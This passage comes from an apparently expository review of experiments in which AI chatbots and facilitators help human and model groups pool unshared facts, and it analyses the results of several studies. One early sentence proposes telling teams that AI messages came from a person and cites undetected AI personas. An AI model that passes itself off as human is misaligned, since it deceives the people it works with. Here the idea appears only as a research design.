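The researchers could then keep the team and the AI's messages the same and change only whether one of the people has also read the AI's facts. If confirmation matters, teams should do better when somebody can say "yes, I saw that too". That would not show that people treat AIs differently from colleagues, since human groups also discount unconfirmed facts. To test whether they do, the researchers could tell half of the teams that the messages came from a person. *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) describes AI personas that their human teammates failed to detect, so passing an AI off as a person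 appears feasible.

A further version would let the partly informed AI list its facts but not recommend anyone. If accuracy rose, that would show that the bad advice had caused some of the harm. *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2025) offers a convenient way to run such comparisons. In its hidden-profile problems, a human leader gathers facts from the team and makes the final decision, and the problems have matched versions for teams of people and teams of AI agents. It also scores decisions on a continuous scale, which gives more information than counting right and wrong answers when there are few teams.

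### Readings that everyone can check

Zercher and colleagues cite a study of hospital teams as evidence that information from an AI can increase information sharing. In *Human-AI teaming*, Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023) observed 180 intensive-care doctors and nurses at a Swiss teaching hospital, in 45 teams of four. Each team diagnosed and treated a mannequin with a life-threatening condition, such as septic shock or a collapsed lung after an accident. The AI was a ventilator that adapts to the patient's breathing. It couldn't converse, so people got information from it by opening tabs on its screen and looking for patterns. The doctors and nurses had worked with it for almost three years on average.

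Observers coded 9,850 actions and remarks. Bienefeld and colleagues then split the teams at the median of their clinical scores and looked at what people did immediately after consulting the ventilator or asking a colleague. The results are z-values, where a value above 1.96 means that one behaviour followed another more often than chance would predict, and a value below −1.96 means less often.

| Sequence of behaviour | Higher-scoring teams | Lower-scoring teams |
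|---|---|---|
| Consulting the ventilator, then proposing a new diagnosis | 3.01 | 1.55 |
| Consulting the ventilator, then voicing a doubt | 5.09 | 0.87 |
| Asking a colleague, then proposing a new diagnosis | −2.68 | −3.03 |
| Asking a colleague, then voicing a doubt | −2.06 | −1.92 |

The better teams differed from the others in what they did after consulting the ventilator. They didn't consult it significantly more often. In one example, a team member disputed a colleague's diagnosis by citing the breathing volumes on the ventilator and what they could hear through the stethoscope. Bienefeld and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to contradict a colleague when they can do so by relaying information from a machine.

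That is plausible, but the study can't establish it. Nobody assigned teams to use the ventilator more or less, and good clinicians may be better at interpreting its readings. The negative values for colleagues might partly reflect that people usually follow a question with an answer rather than a new theory. The teams could also make the diagnosis without the ventilator's information.

For the question of unshared facts, the most important difference between the ventilator and Alex is that anyone at the bedside could look at the ventilator's screen. At first only the machine has a reading, but a colleague can confirm it in seconds. The staff also knew from experience what the ventilator measures. If Zercher and colleagues are right about social validation, people should be willing to use an AI's facts under these conditions, so the two studies are compatible.

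### Early or late

When an AI states its facts during a discussion also seems to matter. In *Chatbot Catalysts*, Gurkan and Yan (2023) had 47 teams of four people rank five new energy drinks by likely profit. Each person had 14 of the 25 pieces of information in the full case. They could keep their notes during the fifteen-minute Zoom discussion, so memory was less of a problem than in the pilot task.

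A chatbot joined each call and posted three useful facts, two minutes apart. It started posting at the beginning of the discussion in about half of the teams and at the halfway point in the rest. A researcher, not an AI, controlled the chatbot and sent every team the same three messages. Participants knew that the chatbot would not answer questions.

Gurkan and Yan scored each ranking out of 12, subtracting a point for each place a drink was out of position. Teams that got the facts early averaged 8.16, and teams that got them late averaged 6.57. A random ranking would average 4. Swapping two neighbouring drinks lowers the score by two points, so the early teams were about two such swaps away from the correct order and the late teams nearly three.

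Raters also scored the teams' discussions, giving each piece of information up to five points depending on whether the team only mentioned it or went on to combine it with something else. The early teams totalled 59.2 points and the late teams 47.7, and most of the difference came in the first half of the discussion. An earlier paper by Yan appears to cover the same 47 teams, so the two papers count as one experiment. In that paper, early teams rated their teammates' information as more valuable than late teams did (4.2 out of 5, against 3.8), but the timing made no significant difference to how teams rated the chatbot's information.

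Gurkan and Yan think that the chatbot set an example by sharing facts, which led people to share their own. A simpler explanation is that the early teams had three important facts for the whole fifteen minutes, while the late teams had them for half as long. Every team had a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether a late one was better than none. It also didn't include a human who shared the same facts at the same moments, a comparison that Gurkan and Yan recommend.

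The three facts were not exclusive to the chatbot either. One team member, or in some teams a pair, also had them and could have confirmed them. In that respect the chatbot resembled the fully informed Alex, so the experiment provides little evidence about facts that only an AI holds.

Even so, it looks safer for the AI to share its facts early. Faulmüller and colleagues found that people who had already picked a favourite mostly failed to use the facts they received afterwards, and Zercher and colleagues' participants had all named a favourite before they met Alex. An AI that shared the same facts before people chose might do better. Nobody seems to have tried this with a partly informed AI.

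### What a stronger model would change

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of Zercher and colleagues' experiment with a newer model. The University of Mannheim's summary from this April still relies on the GPT-3.5 results. The gap is serious because that model dates from early 2023, and current systems are capable of avoiding much of what went wrong in the pairs. A newer model could point out that three candidates tie on the facts it has, ask each person what else they had read, and keep the tally that the pairs didn't. It is less certain that it would do so unprompted, because the models in Ruan and colleagues' experiments improved so much when told to consider what others know.

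A better model doesn't remove people's attachment to a first choice, and it can't make them remember a fact they never read. The participants were also students who met for an hour. People who work with the same assistant for months would learn when its facts are true, as the intensive-care staff did with their ventilator.

Greater trust alone would not have helped the pairs. Every recommendation from the partly informed Alex was wrong, so none of the 28 pairs would have chosen Gamma by following its advice. They needed to believe its facts but disregard its advice, which is hard when both arrive in the same message.

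## Can an AI that holds no facts draw them out of people?

An AI facilitator doesn't recommend anyone or state facts that only it can confirm, so it avoids the difficulty that pairs in Zercher and colleagues' study had with Alex.

Two preregistered experiments, with plans recorded in advance, have tested AI facilitators that hold no facts on groups of strangers in text chats. Alsobay and colleagues found that their facilitator got people to share more facts but did not improve their decisions. Córdova and colleagues found that theirs raised the groups' success rate from about a third to more than half. It may have helped mostly by getting members to agree, since a group succeeded only if everyone in it voted for the right option.

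### Five people and three cities

Alsobay and colleagues asked groups of five to choose one of three imaginary cities, Eldoron, Myloria or Cragnio, to host an international sporting event. Each city had ten facts. If a good fact counts as +1, a bad one as −1 and a neutral one as 0, Eldoron scores 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. However, five of Eldoron's seven advantages were each known to only one member at first, while every advantage of Myloria was known to at least two. Each member's own facts gave Myloria a score of 3 and Eldoron only 1 or 2, so all five had reason to start out favouring Myloria even though Eldoron was the better choice.

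The groups had ten minutes to discuss the choice. Members could see their own facts throughout, but the software stopped them from copying and pasting. The researchers randomly assigned 281 groups to four conditions. Some groups had no help. Others saw a message at the start saying that people might have different information and should encourage everyone to share it. In the third condition, a sixth participant acted as facilitator, and in the fourth, GPT-4o did. Both kinds of facilitator had to make sure that everyone shared what they knew and keep track of the pros and cons. GPT-4o posted every 90 seconds and whenever somebody addressed it.

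| | No facilitator | One-time message | Human facilitator | AI facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra facts mentioned, out of 30, compared with no facilitator | – | 1.3 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| Groups in which every member added a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| Groups whose stated facts favoured Eldoron | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| Groups that chose Eldoron | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

Only the AI significantly increased the number of facts groups mentioned, and it did better than both the message and the human facilitators. With the AI, groups put more facts into their messages but didn't write more of them.

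The AI probably achieved this by calling on quiet members. On average, 68% of its messages in a discussion addressed somebody directly, compared with 25% of the human facilitators' messages, and nearly a quarter of those facilitators never did this. With the AI, the least active member contributed more new facts than without a facilitator, but the most active member did not. Among groups in which everyone contributed something, the least active member's contribution was similar in all four conditions, so the AI seems to have helped mainly by getting silent people to say something.

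The human facilitators were ordinary participants recruited online, and trained ones might have done better. The human facilitators' messages averaged nine words, while the AI's averaged 79, so the AI added about 550 words to a ten-minute chat. Participants rated the AI better than the human facilitators at drawing out and summarising information, but also more distracting. Some liked it when the AI called on quiet members, while one felt pressured and "singled out".

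### More facts but no better decisions

The differences in the groups' final choices were not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the AI's effect, compared with no facilitator, runs from about 23 percentage points worse to 6 points better. The AI may therefore have harmed decisions or helped them a little, but a large improvement is unlikely.

In 44 of the 70 groups with an AI, the facts that members stated favoured Eldoron, the best choice, but only 16 of those groups chose it. This looks like the failure of integration that Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt found in people who had read every fact.

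The AI drew out more facts, but they did little to change which city the evidence favoured. Without a facilitator, the stated facts already favoured Eldoron in 42 of 70 groups. Even if every group had decided by counting its facts, the AI would have produced only two more correct decisions. An extra 2.9 facts is about one per city, and six of the thirty facts were neutral. The AI also seems to have encouraged groups to cover the cities more evenly, so some of the extra facts must have concerned Cragnio or supported Myloria.

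Alsobay and colleagues also estimated how strongly the stated facts were associated with each group's choice. In choices between Eldoron and Myloria, one point in Myloria's score counted about as much as 1.9 points in Eldoron's. If a discussion gives Eldoron a score of 5 and Myloria 3, a simple count favours Eldoron, but the estimated weights make the group slightly more likely to choose Myloria (56% to 44%, leaving Cragnio aside).

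Groups may have given Myloria's facts too much weight because everyone liked Myloria at the start. Or groups that were already going to choose Myloria may have brought up more of its good points. Because the choice may have influenced which facts were mentioned, the researchers describe the weights as associations.

Some groups may also have had good reasons to prefer Myloria. The instructions said that all three cities could host the event and might differ only in "non-critical ways", and they gave no rule for weighing the facts. In a separate survey, people mostly agreed with the researchers about which facts were good and which were bad, but a group could still care more about Myloria's eager volunteers than about Eldoron's comfortable breezes. The experiment had no full-profile groups, so we don't know how many would have chosen Eldoron given every fact. With all thirty facts included,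 the estimated model gives Eldoron a 67% chance of being chosen. This is only a rough guide because few groups can have stated nearly all of the facts, but it suggests that a facilitator that brought out nearly everything could have improved decisions.

### A facilitator that decides when to speak

Córdova and colleagues asked groups of three to choose one of three candidates for a professorship. Each candidate had ten attributes, such as teaching and publications, rated average, good or exceptional. All three members saw four of these attributes, and each member also saw two that the others did not. The researchers told everyone that the right candidate was the one with the most exceptional ratings, and participants had to pass a check on this rule before continuing. Each member earned an extra $1.50 if all three voted for the right candidate.

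| Exceptional ratings visible to | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first member | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| The second member | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| The third member | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| The whole group, after pooling | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Each member's facts favoured a different candidate, and the first member's favoured A, the right one. The task is therefore not a strict hidden profile, because the first member can argue for the right answer from the start, without knowing it is right.

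The facilitator consisted of two copies of GPT-5. Software checked the chat for new messages every ten seconds. When it found one, the first copy scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100 according to how helpful they would be at that moment:

- A summary scored higher when people were discussing several things at once, repeating themselves or asking what they had covered.
- A nudge scored higher when a member had gone quiet or had spoken only in general terms.
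- A devil's-advocate message scored higher when everyone agreed quickly without exploring alternatives.

An intervention scored lower if the AI had recently made a similar one or if the discussion had just begun. If the highest score was above 70, the second copy wrote the message in fewer than 75 words. The instructions defined scores between 60 and 70 as a "moderate need", so the facilitator spoke only when it judged the need to be more than moderate. If somebody posted while the AI was preparing its message, the software discarded it and started again with the updated chat.

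The AI had neither the candidates' ratings nor the right answer, but it had more information about the task than GPT-4o had in the other experiment. When it addressed the whole group, its instructions listed the attributes each member knew about, so it could prompt the member who knew about teaching and mentorship to discuss them. Its instructions for summaries also gave a format that counted each candidate's exceptional ratings. The right candidate had the most of these, so an accurate summary would show the answer once the members had stated all the relevant ratings.

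Forty-six groups had no facilitator. In another 46, each member had their own AI, whose messages nobody else could see. In the last 46, one AI wrote to the whole group. All three members voted for A in 15 of the groups without a facilitator (32.6%) and in 26 of the groups in each AI condition (56.5%).

### Private and public messages

Private and public messages had identical success rates, but with only 46 groups in each condition, the true rates could still differ by about 20 percentage points in either direction.

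Private and public messages seem to have affected the discussions differently. Of the six unshared facts about candidate A, groups mentioned an average of 1.7 without a facilitator, 1.9 with private messages and 2.3 with public ones. Only the increase with public messages was statistically significant. Private messages had a clearer effect on repetition. For the same number of messages and facts, groups that received them repeated shared facts about half as often as groups without a facilitator. Repetition was 38% lower with public messages, but this difference could have been due to chance.

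Even with public messages, groups left more than half of the unshared facts about A unmentioned. This is less serious than it sounds, because three of the six facts were ratings of "good", which didn't count under the rule, so members had little reason to mention them.

A public message also reaches three people at once. In the public condition, about 59% of participants saw a nudge and 76% saw a devil's-advocate message, compared with 22% and 56% in the private condition. Seeing the AI nudge somebody else might remind people to share their own facts, but the experiment doesn't separate that effect from the nudge's effect on the person it addressed.

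Participants rated the public facilitator higher on all eight survey questions, and seven of the differences were statistically significant. The largest difference was in how much they felt they were collaborating with it. Some people with private facilitators disliked that members of their group received different messages. Córdova and colleagues suggest that private messages may still suit tasks that call for more personal help, and they cite earlier research in which private nudges worked better than public ones. Some participants in Alsobay and colleagues' study disliked being called on in front of others, and private messages might also suit people like them. For a short discussion like this one, though, public messages seem the better default, since people preferred them and they brought out at least as many facts.

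### Agreement or discovery?

Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for A. A facilitator could therefore raise the success rate by helping groups discover that A was best, or by getting one member to go along with two who already favored A.

The researchers report how facilitation changed the odds of a unanimous vote for any candidate. Their figures imply the following numbers of groups.

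| | No facilitator | Private messages | Public messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous for the right candidate | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Unanimous for a wrong candidate | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Not unanimous | 23 | 9 | 8 |
| Share of unanimous groups that were right | 65% | 70% | 68% |

Facilitation greatly increased agreement but hardly changed how often groups were right when they agreed. The success rate was 32.6% for groups without a facilitator and 56.5% for groups with public messages. If the groups without a facilitator had agreed as often as those with public messages, and 65% of the agreeing groups had still been right, their success rate would have been 54%. By this calculation, about 21 of the 24 percentage points of improvement came from more agreement. For private messages, about 20 points did.

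People's messages are consistent with this. In discussions of the same length, groups with either kind of facilitator wrote nearly 60% more messages agreeing on a candidate. Groups with public messages also wrote 54% more about how to reach a decision, such as asking whom to settle on. The AI may have prompted some of this. When playing devil's advocate, it was instructed to state the group's current consensus before arguing for a rival, so a message meant to slow agreement could also have shown everyone which candidate was ahead.

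Still, each AI condition had 14 or 15 more unanimous groups than the condition without a facilitator, and 11 of those extra groups were right. Only about five would have been right if the AI had pushed split groups into choosing a candidate at random. But one member of every group had reason to favour A from the start, and some of the split groups may already have had two votes for A. In those groups, an AI that only encouraged people to settle on the leading candidate would have produced mostly correct decisions.

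In the supplementary results, Córdova and colleagues examined discovery by counting how many members of each group had a reason to choose A after the discussion. A member had a reason if A had more exceptional ratings than either rival, counting what the member had read and what others had said. Only the first member had such a reason before the discussion, so if the discussion made the answer clearer to the group, at least two members would have one afterward. The table shows how many groups voted unanimously for A.

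| Members with a reason to choose A after the discussion | No facilitator | Private messages | Public messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or one | 6 of 28 (21%) | 15 of 33 (45%) | 10 of 23 (43%) |
| Two or three | 9 of 18 (50%) | 11 of 13 (85%) | 16 of 23 (70%) |

With public messages, the number of groups in which at least two members had a reason rose from 18 to 23. With private messages, it was only 13. Discovery therefore explains none of the improvement with private messages and little of it with public messages. If groups with public messages had stated the same facts but used them only as well as groups without a facilitator, about 36% would have succeeded, compared with 32.6% of groups without a facilitator.

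In 19 groups, no member had a reason to choose A after the discussion, even though the first member had started with one. This can happen when members share only some of the facts. The first member begins with three exceptional ratings for A and two for C. If the third member mentions C's exceptional research coverage, the candidates are tied at three each until somebody also mentions A's exceptional collaborations. A facilitator that brings out one more fact can therefore move a group further from the answer before bringing it closer.

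The most surprising result is in the first row, where more than 40% of groups with a facilitator voted unanimously for A even though at most one member had heard enough to know that A was best. Some members may have followed a confident colleague. Others may have learned more than the table shows, because it counts only ratings that people linked to a named attribute. Someone could say that A was exceptional in three areas without naming them, and a listener might reasonably take that into account. But as with any recommendation, the listener couldn't tell whether they had already counted some of those areas.

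Córdova and colleagues suggest that private messages could have made people give facts more weight, for example by repeating a point that contradicted their first preference or confirming what another member had said. This would be better integration, but it would look the same in the table as simple pressure to agree. Some of the cells are also very small, and the researchers describe these results as exploratory. The table is much stronger evidence that discovery was limited than of what happened instead.

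### When groups already agree

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial check on the agreement explanation. In two experiments, 879 people in groups of three discussed how to divide money among charities. The task had no right answer, but the researchers told participants that a group's choices would have more influence on a real $7,200 donation if its members agreed. Each discussion lasted five minutes. The larger experiment, with 225 groups, compared no facilitator with two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash. One mainly summarised the discussion, while the other looked for problems such as early agreement or unexplained opinions and tried to correct them.

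Neither version significantly increased agreement, which had little room to rise because the median was already 100 on a scale from 0 to 100. This fits the idea that a facilitator increases agreement only where people would otherwise remain divided, as half of Córdova and colleagues' unfacilitated groups did. But the support is weak, because a facilitator that never increased agreement would have produced the same result.

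The experiment also showed that a facilitator can change a decision without recommending anything. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less of the money with one AI facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the other, than it did without an AI facilitator. Based on the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues think the AI made unusual proposals more influential by repeating them in its summaries. This seems plausible, since repetition also swayed the listeners in Fiedler and colleagues' study.

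Participants preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. However, messages were no more evenly divided among members than without one, and people wrote slightly fewer of them. Córdova and colleagues also found no change in how evenly members participated. Groups of three may need little help with this, whereas most of Alsobay and colleagues' unfacilitated groups of five had at least one member who added no new fact.

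### Why the two experiments disagree

Chance probably doesn't explain the difference between the two main experiments. When we combine the private and public conditions, the improvement in Córdova and colleagues' experiment has a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 41 percentage points. The interval for the AI in Alsobay and colleagues' experiment has an upper limit of 6 points. But the experiments differed in almost every respect.

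| | Alsobay and colleagues | Córdova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Group size | Five | Three |
| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| When the AI spoke | Every 90 seconds, or when addressed | When it judged that a message would help |
| What the AI did | Called on members and tracked pros and cons | Summarised, nudged and played devil's advocate |
| What the AI knew about the facts | Nothing | The names of the unshared attributes, but not the ratings |
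| Rule for choosing | None | Most exceptional ratings |
| Pay | The same for everyone | Bonus for a unanimous correct vote |
| Members' own facts favoured | The same wrong city | Three different candidates, including the right one |
| A group was correct if | Most members reported the right city | All members voted for the right candidate |

The last row probably accounts for much of the difference. Alsobay and colleagues asked members what their group had decided, not what each preferred. All members gave the same answer in 254 of the 281 groups, so more agreement could hardly have raised the success rate. If most of the other experiment's improvement came from agreement, the same facilitator would have had a much smaller effect on this measure.

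The members' starting preferences probably matter too. In experiments without AI, *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* found that 7% of groups chose correctly when all three members favoured the same wrong candidate, compared with 62% when members disagreed and one favoured the right candidate. In *The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups* (Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues, 2001), groups of three also chose among three candidates for a professorship, and half chose correctly when each member preferred a different candidate. When members disagree, a facilitator that keeps the discussion going gives the person who is right more time to persuade the others. But if all five members like Myloria, nobody argues for Eldoron, and a summary of their comments may mostly support Myloria.

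The counting rule would also make the AI's summaries more useful. Alsobay and colleagues' AI kept a tally too, but its groups had no reason to think that the city with the most good points should win. In the other experiment, everyone knew that the option with the highest count was the right choice, so a summary showing four exceptional ratings for A and three for each rival would be hard to dispute. Members earned a bonus only for a correct decision, which gave them a reason to follow the count even when it went against their favourite. The groups without a facilitator had the same rule and bonus, so the rule and bonus alone can't explain the improvement, but they could have made the facilitator more effective.

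The other differences are harder to assess. GPT-5 is a stronger model than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o got people to share facts, and it's not clear that a stronger model would have made them weigh those facts better. Choosing when to speak probably made the AI less disruptive. The devil's-advocate messages might have kept some groups from agreeing too early. But people saw fewer of them in the private condition, which had the same success rate as the public one, so these messages are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

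The two experiments are useful mainly for showing how much the outcome depends on the task and on the definition of a correct decision. Neither result is a good prediction of how facilitators that use current models would perform.

### How to separate the explanations

Córdova and colleagues already have data that would help, because every participant chose a candidate privately before the discussion and voted individually after it. The number of groups with at least two votes for A should be similar in all three conditions if facilitation mainly brought people into line, but clearly higher with a facilitator if it helped people discover or weigh the facts. Comparing each member's two choices would also show who moved towards whom.

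A new experiment could then compare three conditions, keeping the task, counting rule and bonus the same. Some groups would have no facilitator, some would have an AI that only reminded members to settle on one candidate before voting, and some would have the full facilitator, with its summaries, nudges and devil's-advocate messages. If the reminder worked as well as the full facilitator, the improvement would come from members agreeing on a candidate. If the full facilitator did better and more members had a reason to choose A, discovery would be the more likely explanation. If it did better without giving more members a reason, people were probably making better use of the same facts.

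The researchers should run each condition with two versions of the task, one in which members start with different favourites and one in which they all favour the same wrong candidate. The second version would be a strict hidden profile, where only encouraging agreement should mostly produce unanimous mistakes. The researchers should record both majority and unanimous decisions.

This experiment would need about 165 groups in each condition to reliably detect an improvement from 33% to 48%. All six combinations would take nearly a thousand groups, about seven times as many as Córdova and colleagues had. A smaller experiment could start with the common wrong favourite and compare only the reminder with the full facilitator, because in that case a facilitator would have to bring out and explain the facts to improve the decision.

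## Protocols for eliciting unshared information

Elicitation protocols range from a single sentence in the instructions to software that decides who should speak next after each message. Each targets a particular cause of failure, such as members not realising that their facts differ or settling on a favourite too soon, and may not address the others.

### Telling people about the task and each other

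Stasser and Stewart (1992), in *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, had students read a murder mystery and then discuss it in groups. Some groups believed they had enough evidence to identify the culprit, and others believed they didn't. When the critical clues were unshared, 67% of the groups that thought the case was solvable named the guilty suspect, compared with 35% of the others. The groups that thought the case was solvable also focused more on the critical clues.

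Telling a group that its question has a right answer probably works by discouraging bargaining. Members then have more reason to look at the evidence instead of just taking a vote. But the instruction isn't enough when everyone starts out favouring the same wrong option. In their 2006 experiment on dissent, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues told every group that its members had different facts and that one candidate was clearly the best, yet groups that began in agreement on a wrong candidate still nearly always failed to choose the right one. Also, nobody can honestly tell a real hiring committee that exactly one applicant is the correct choice.

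A second kind of announcement concerns who knows what. Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum (1995), in *Expert Roles and Information Exchange during Discussion*, considered whether assigning members expert roles would offset groups' tendency to omit facts that only one member holds. Such a role could help with surfacing, because the expert learns that the others lack certain facts, and with integration, because the others have a reason to believe a fact they can't confirm.

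It seems to matter how many group members know who the expert is. Researchers writing for Social Science Space describe an experiment in which groups made a decision about a fictional company and one member had more information than the rest. The researchers varied how many members knew who that was. Groups in which a majority knew discussed unique information much more thoroughly than groups in which half or fewer did. If the same holds for an AI, most of the committee, and not only the person who set up the assistant, would need to know which documents it has read.

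### Real and staged disagreement

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues used essentially the same pilot task that Zercher and colleagues later gave to teams with a chatbot. Participants studied their facts and privately named a favourite, and the researchers then formed groups of three based on those preferences.

| Members' preferences before discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All favour the same wrong candidate | 7% (2 of 28) |
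| Members disagree, and all are wrong | 26% (12 of 46) |
| Members disagree, and one is right | 62% (26 of 42) |
| Full profile | 100% (19 of 19) |

In the second row, nobody began with the right answer, so disagreement must have helped in some way other than giving the best candidate a supporter. Groups with any disagreement talked for 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for the others, and mentioned 71% of the facts instead of 54%. They were almost as biased towards mentioning shared facts, but because they mentioned more facts overall, they also brought up more about the best candidate. One of the groups that agreed from the start mentioned no facts, and its members just compared favourites.

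The difference between 7% and 26% is barely statistically significant, and the researchers could not assign people to groups entirely at random. Still, the result is a good argument for including people who disagree. But a hidden profile tends to make everyone agree, so there may be no dissenter to include.

An AI could play the dissenter instead. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this with GPT-3.5 in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*. Their 120 groups saw predictions from a separate AI model called RiskComp, then predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. The devil's advocate argued against either the group's majority or RiskComp. It either posted three objections at the start or replied throughout the discussion.

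Of the four versions, only the one that argued against RiskComp and kept replying made groups significantly more accurate than groups without a devil's advocate. The improvement was 0.135 standard deviations, or perhaps six percentage points. It could easily be luck, because four versions were tested and the result was close to the significance threshold (p = 0.047). The improvement came mainly from cases similar to RiskComp's training data, although RiskComp made more mistakes on unfamiliar cases. People who worked with this version gave their own performance and their teamwork the lowest ratings, so the version with the highest ratings is not necessarily the most useful.

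All members saw the same profile of each defendant, so there were no unshared facts to bring out. The experiment instead tests whether objections make people reconsider. An AI's objections might also make it easier for people to voice their own. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior group member said of the AI devil's advocate, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Another junior member saw little point in the extra effort if the decision stayed the same.

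Staged dissent can sharply reduce the performance of groups of models. Li and colleagues told one agent in each group of four to take an adversarial stance on their three original HiddenBench tasks. Gemini-2.5-Flash's score fell from 88.9% to 30.6%, although GPT-4.1's rose from 23.3% to 49.2%. The Gemini agents had been exchanging facts well without a dissenter, and the arguments seem to have interfered.

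### Facts before preferences

A group could try to limit the harm from early preferences by agreeing that nobody will name a favourite until all the facts are out. This rule targets bargaining most directly, because members can't settle on the majority's choice before they know what it is. It also removes the pressure to defend a position they have just taken in public.

The evidence for the rule against announcing preferences is indirect. Faulmüller and colleagues' participants did far better when they received all the facts before choosing, but they worked alone, and those who chose early did so in private, so the rule wouldn't have helped them. To get the full benefit, a group would have to collect its facts before members had time to make up their minds, ideally as soon as they had read their files.

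The rule also conflicts somewhat with the findings on dissent, since people can't react to a disagreement they don't know about. The obvious compromise is to pool the facts first, then have everyone reveal their preferences at the same time and discuss any differences.

An AI could also prepare people before they meet. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, a different team from the one behind HiddenBench, tried this in a trial published in October 2026. It involved 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three, who discussed Medicaid work requirements, public broadcasting or live facial recognition by the police. Beforehand, everyone spent seven minutes on one of three activities:

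- Some talked to a chatbot that asked for their view, helped them separate what they knew from what they assumed, and had them consider how an opponent might reason.
- Some answered much the same questions in writing, without an AI.
- Some watched an unrelated video.

The researchers scored the discussions with the Discourse Quality Index, which measures, among other things, how well people justify their claims and whether they respect counterarguments. Groups prepared by the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that had watched the video, so about 62% of them scored above the median video group. They scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than groups that had reflected in writing. Writing alone made no detectable difference to the discussion, and it left people with slightly more extreme views than the video did.

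The trial did not measure how many facts people pooled, and everyone discussing a policy had read the same briefing. The benefit came from groups with opposing views, and in the 88 groups without them, discussion quality was about the same whichever activity people had done. Members of hidden-profile groups often begin on the same side, so these groups may resemble the 88 that showed no clear benefit. Using the same model, Gemma 4, as both chatbot and judge is also a small concern, though checks against a second model and human readers supported its scores.

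A version of this chatbot for hidden-profile tasks could ask people what they had read that their colleagues might not have. That would directly address people forgetting information or not mentioning it, whereas the original addressed one-sided reasoning.

### Two rounds of facts, then a vote

HiddenBench's authors designed a short protocol for groups of models. It has two stages:

1. In the Exchange stage, which lasts two rounds, each agent shares one or two facts relevant to the decision and gives one reason why the current front-runner may be wrong.
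2. In the Decide stage, each agent summarises the strongest evidence and whatever is still uncertain, then votes.

The protocol makes each agent contribute facts and delays the vote, but it doesn't tell agents that their information differs. Asking for a reason against the front-runner suits a hidden profile particularly well, because such reasons are mostly unshared. In the evacuation task, an agent asked to criticise West City has an obvious reason to mention that the river is just below the bridge.

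| Model | Ordinary discussion | Exchange, then Decide |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.7% | 80.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 17.3% | 72.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 4.3% | 74.3% |

Ordinary discussion scored strangely low on these same 18 tasks, so the true improvement may be smaller. Even so, 80% is close to the 92.6% that GPT-4.1 reached when software disclosed every fact. Li and colleagues tested the protocol only as a whole, so we don't know whether the facts, the criticism or the delay accounted for most of the improvement.

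The tasks are small, which makes the protocol look better than it might on larger ones. Four agents that each share up to two facts in each of two rounds can make sixteen statements, and the evacuation task has only eleven facts. Agents that mostly avoid repeating one another can therefore share nearly all the facts without working out what the others don't know.

### Consilience

Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, replaced the fixed schedule with a controller that chooses the next step after each message based on the discussion. Neither the controller nor the software that selects the speaker answers the question or supplies facts.

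**Measure the discussion.** Every agent privately reports a probability for each possible answer. The software averages these and calculates six numbers:

- uncertainty, or how evenly the average is spread over the answers
- disagreement, or how far agents' probabilities differ from the average
- repetition in the latest message
- new evidence in the latest message
- the length of the discussion so far
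- premature consensus

The premature-consensus score applies only in the first few rounds, and only when the leading answer's average probability is above 0.70 and the new-evidence score is below 0.30. The score is that average probability multiplied by one minus the new-evidence score. For example, if the leading answer's average probability is 0.9 and the last message scored 0.1 for new evidence, the premature-consensus score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.81.

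A weighted sum combines the six numbers into one score, where lower is better. New evidence lowers the score, and everything else raises it.

**Propose an intervention.** The controller has four to choose from. In the simplest version, fixed rules make the choice.

| Intervention | What the speaker has to do | When the rules choose it | Who speaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge | Look for weaknesses in the leading answer | The group is confident but recent evidence is weak | The agent furthest from the group's average |
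| Clarify | Explain the evidence behind a differing view | Disagreement is high | The agent furthest from the group's average |
| Seek evidence | Give one relevant fact that nobody has shared, and say what it implies | Recent messages are repetitive or uninformative | The agent who has spoken least |
| Route | Briefly share facts that help tell the answers apart | None of the above applies | The agent who has spoken least |

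Some versions of the controller can also call a vote. The choice of speaker is based on two guesses: that an agent with an unusual view has unusual evidence, and that a quiet agent still has something to share.

**Check the proposal.** The software tries each available intervention on a copy of the discussion and recalculates the score. An intervention's regret is how much worse its result is than the best intervention's. If the best intervention, a request for evidence, would lower the score by 0.25 and a challenge would lower it by 0.10, the challenge has a regret of 0.15. The software accepts a proposal only if its regret is within a threshold, and otherwise uses the best intervention instead.

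The threshold comes from earlier practice discussions. With 99 discussions and a target of 90%, it is the 90th smallest regret that the controller's proposals produced in the same round. If the threshold is 0.12, the software rejects the challenge and asks for evidence.

The chosen agent posts its message, all agents update their probabilities, and the cycle either repeats or ends. When it ends, the agents vote. The most popular answer wins, and the agents' confidence breaks ties.

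Babu and colleagues use the practice discussions to prove that, if a new discussion is statistically similar to them, the controller's proposal has at least a 90% chance of falling within the threshold at any round the discussion reaches.

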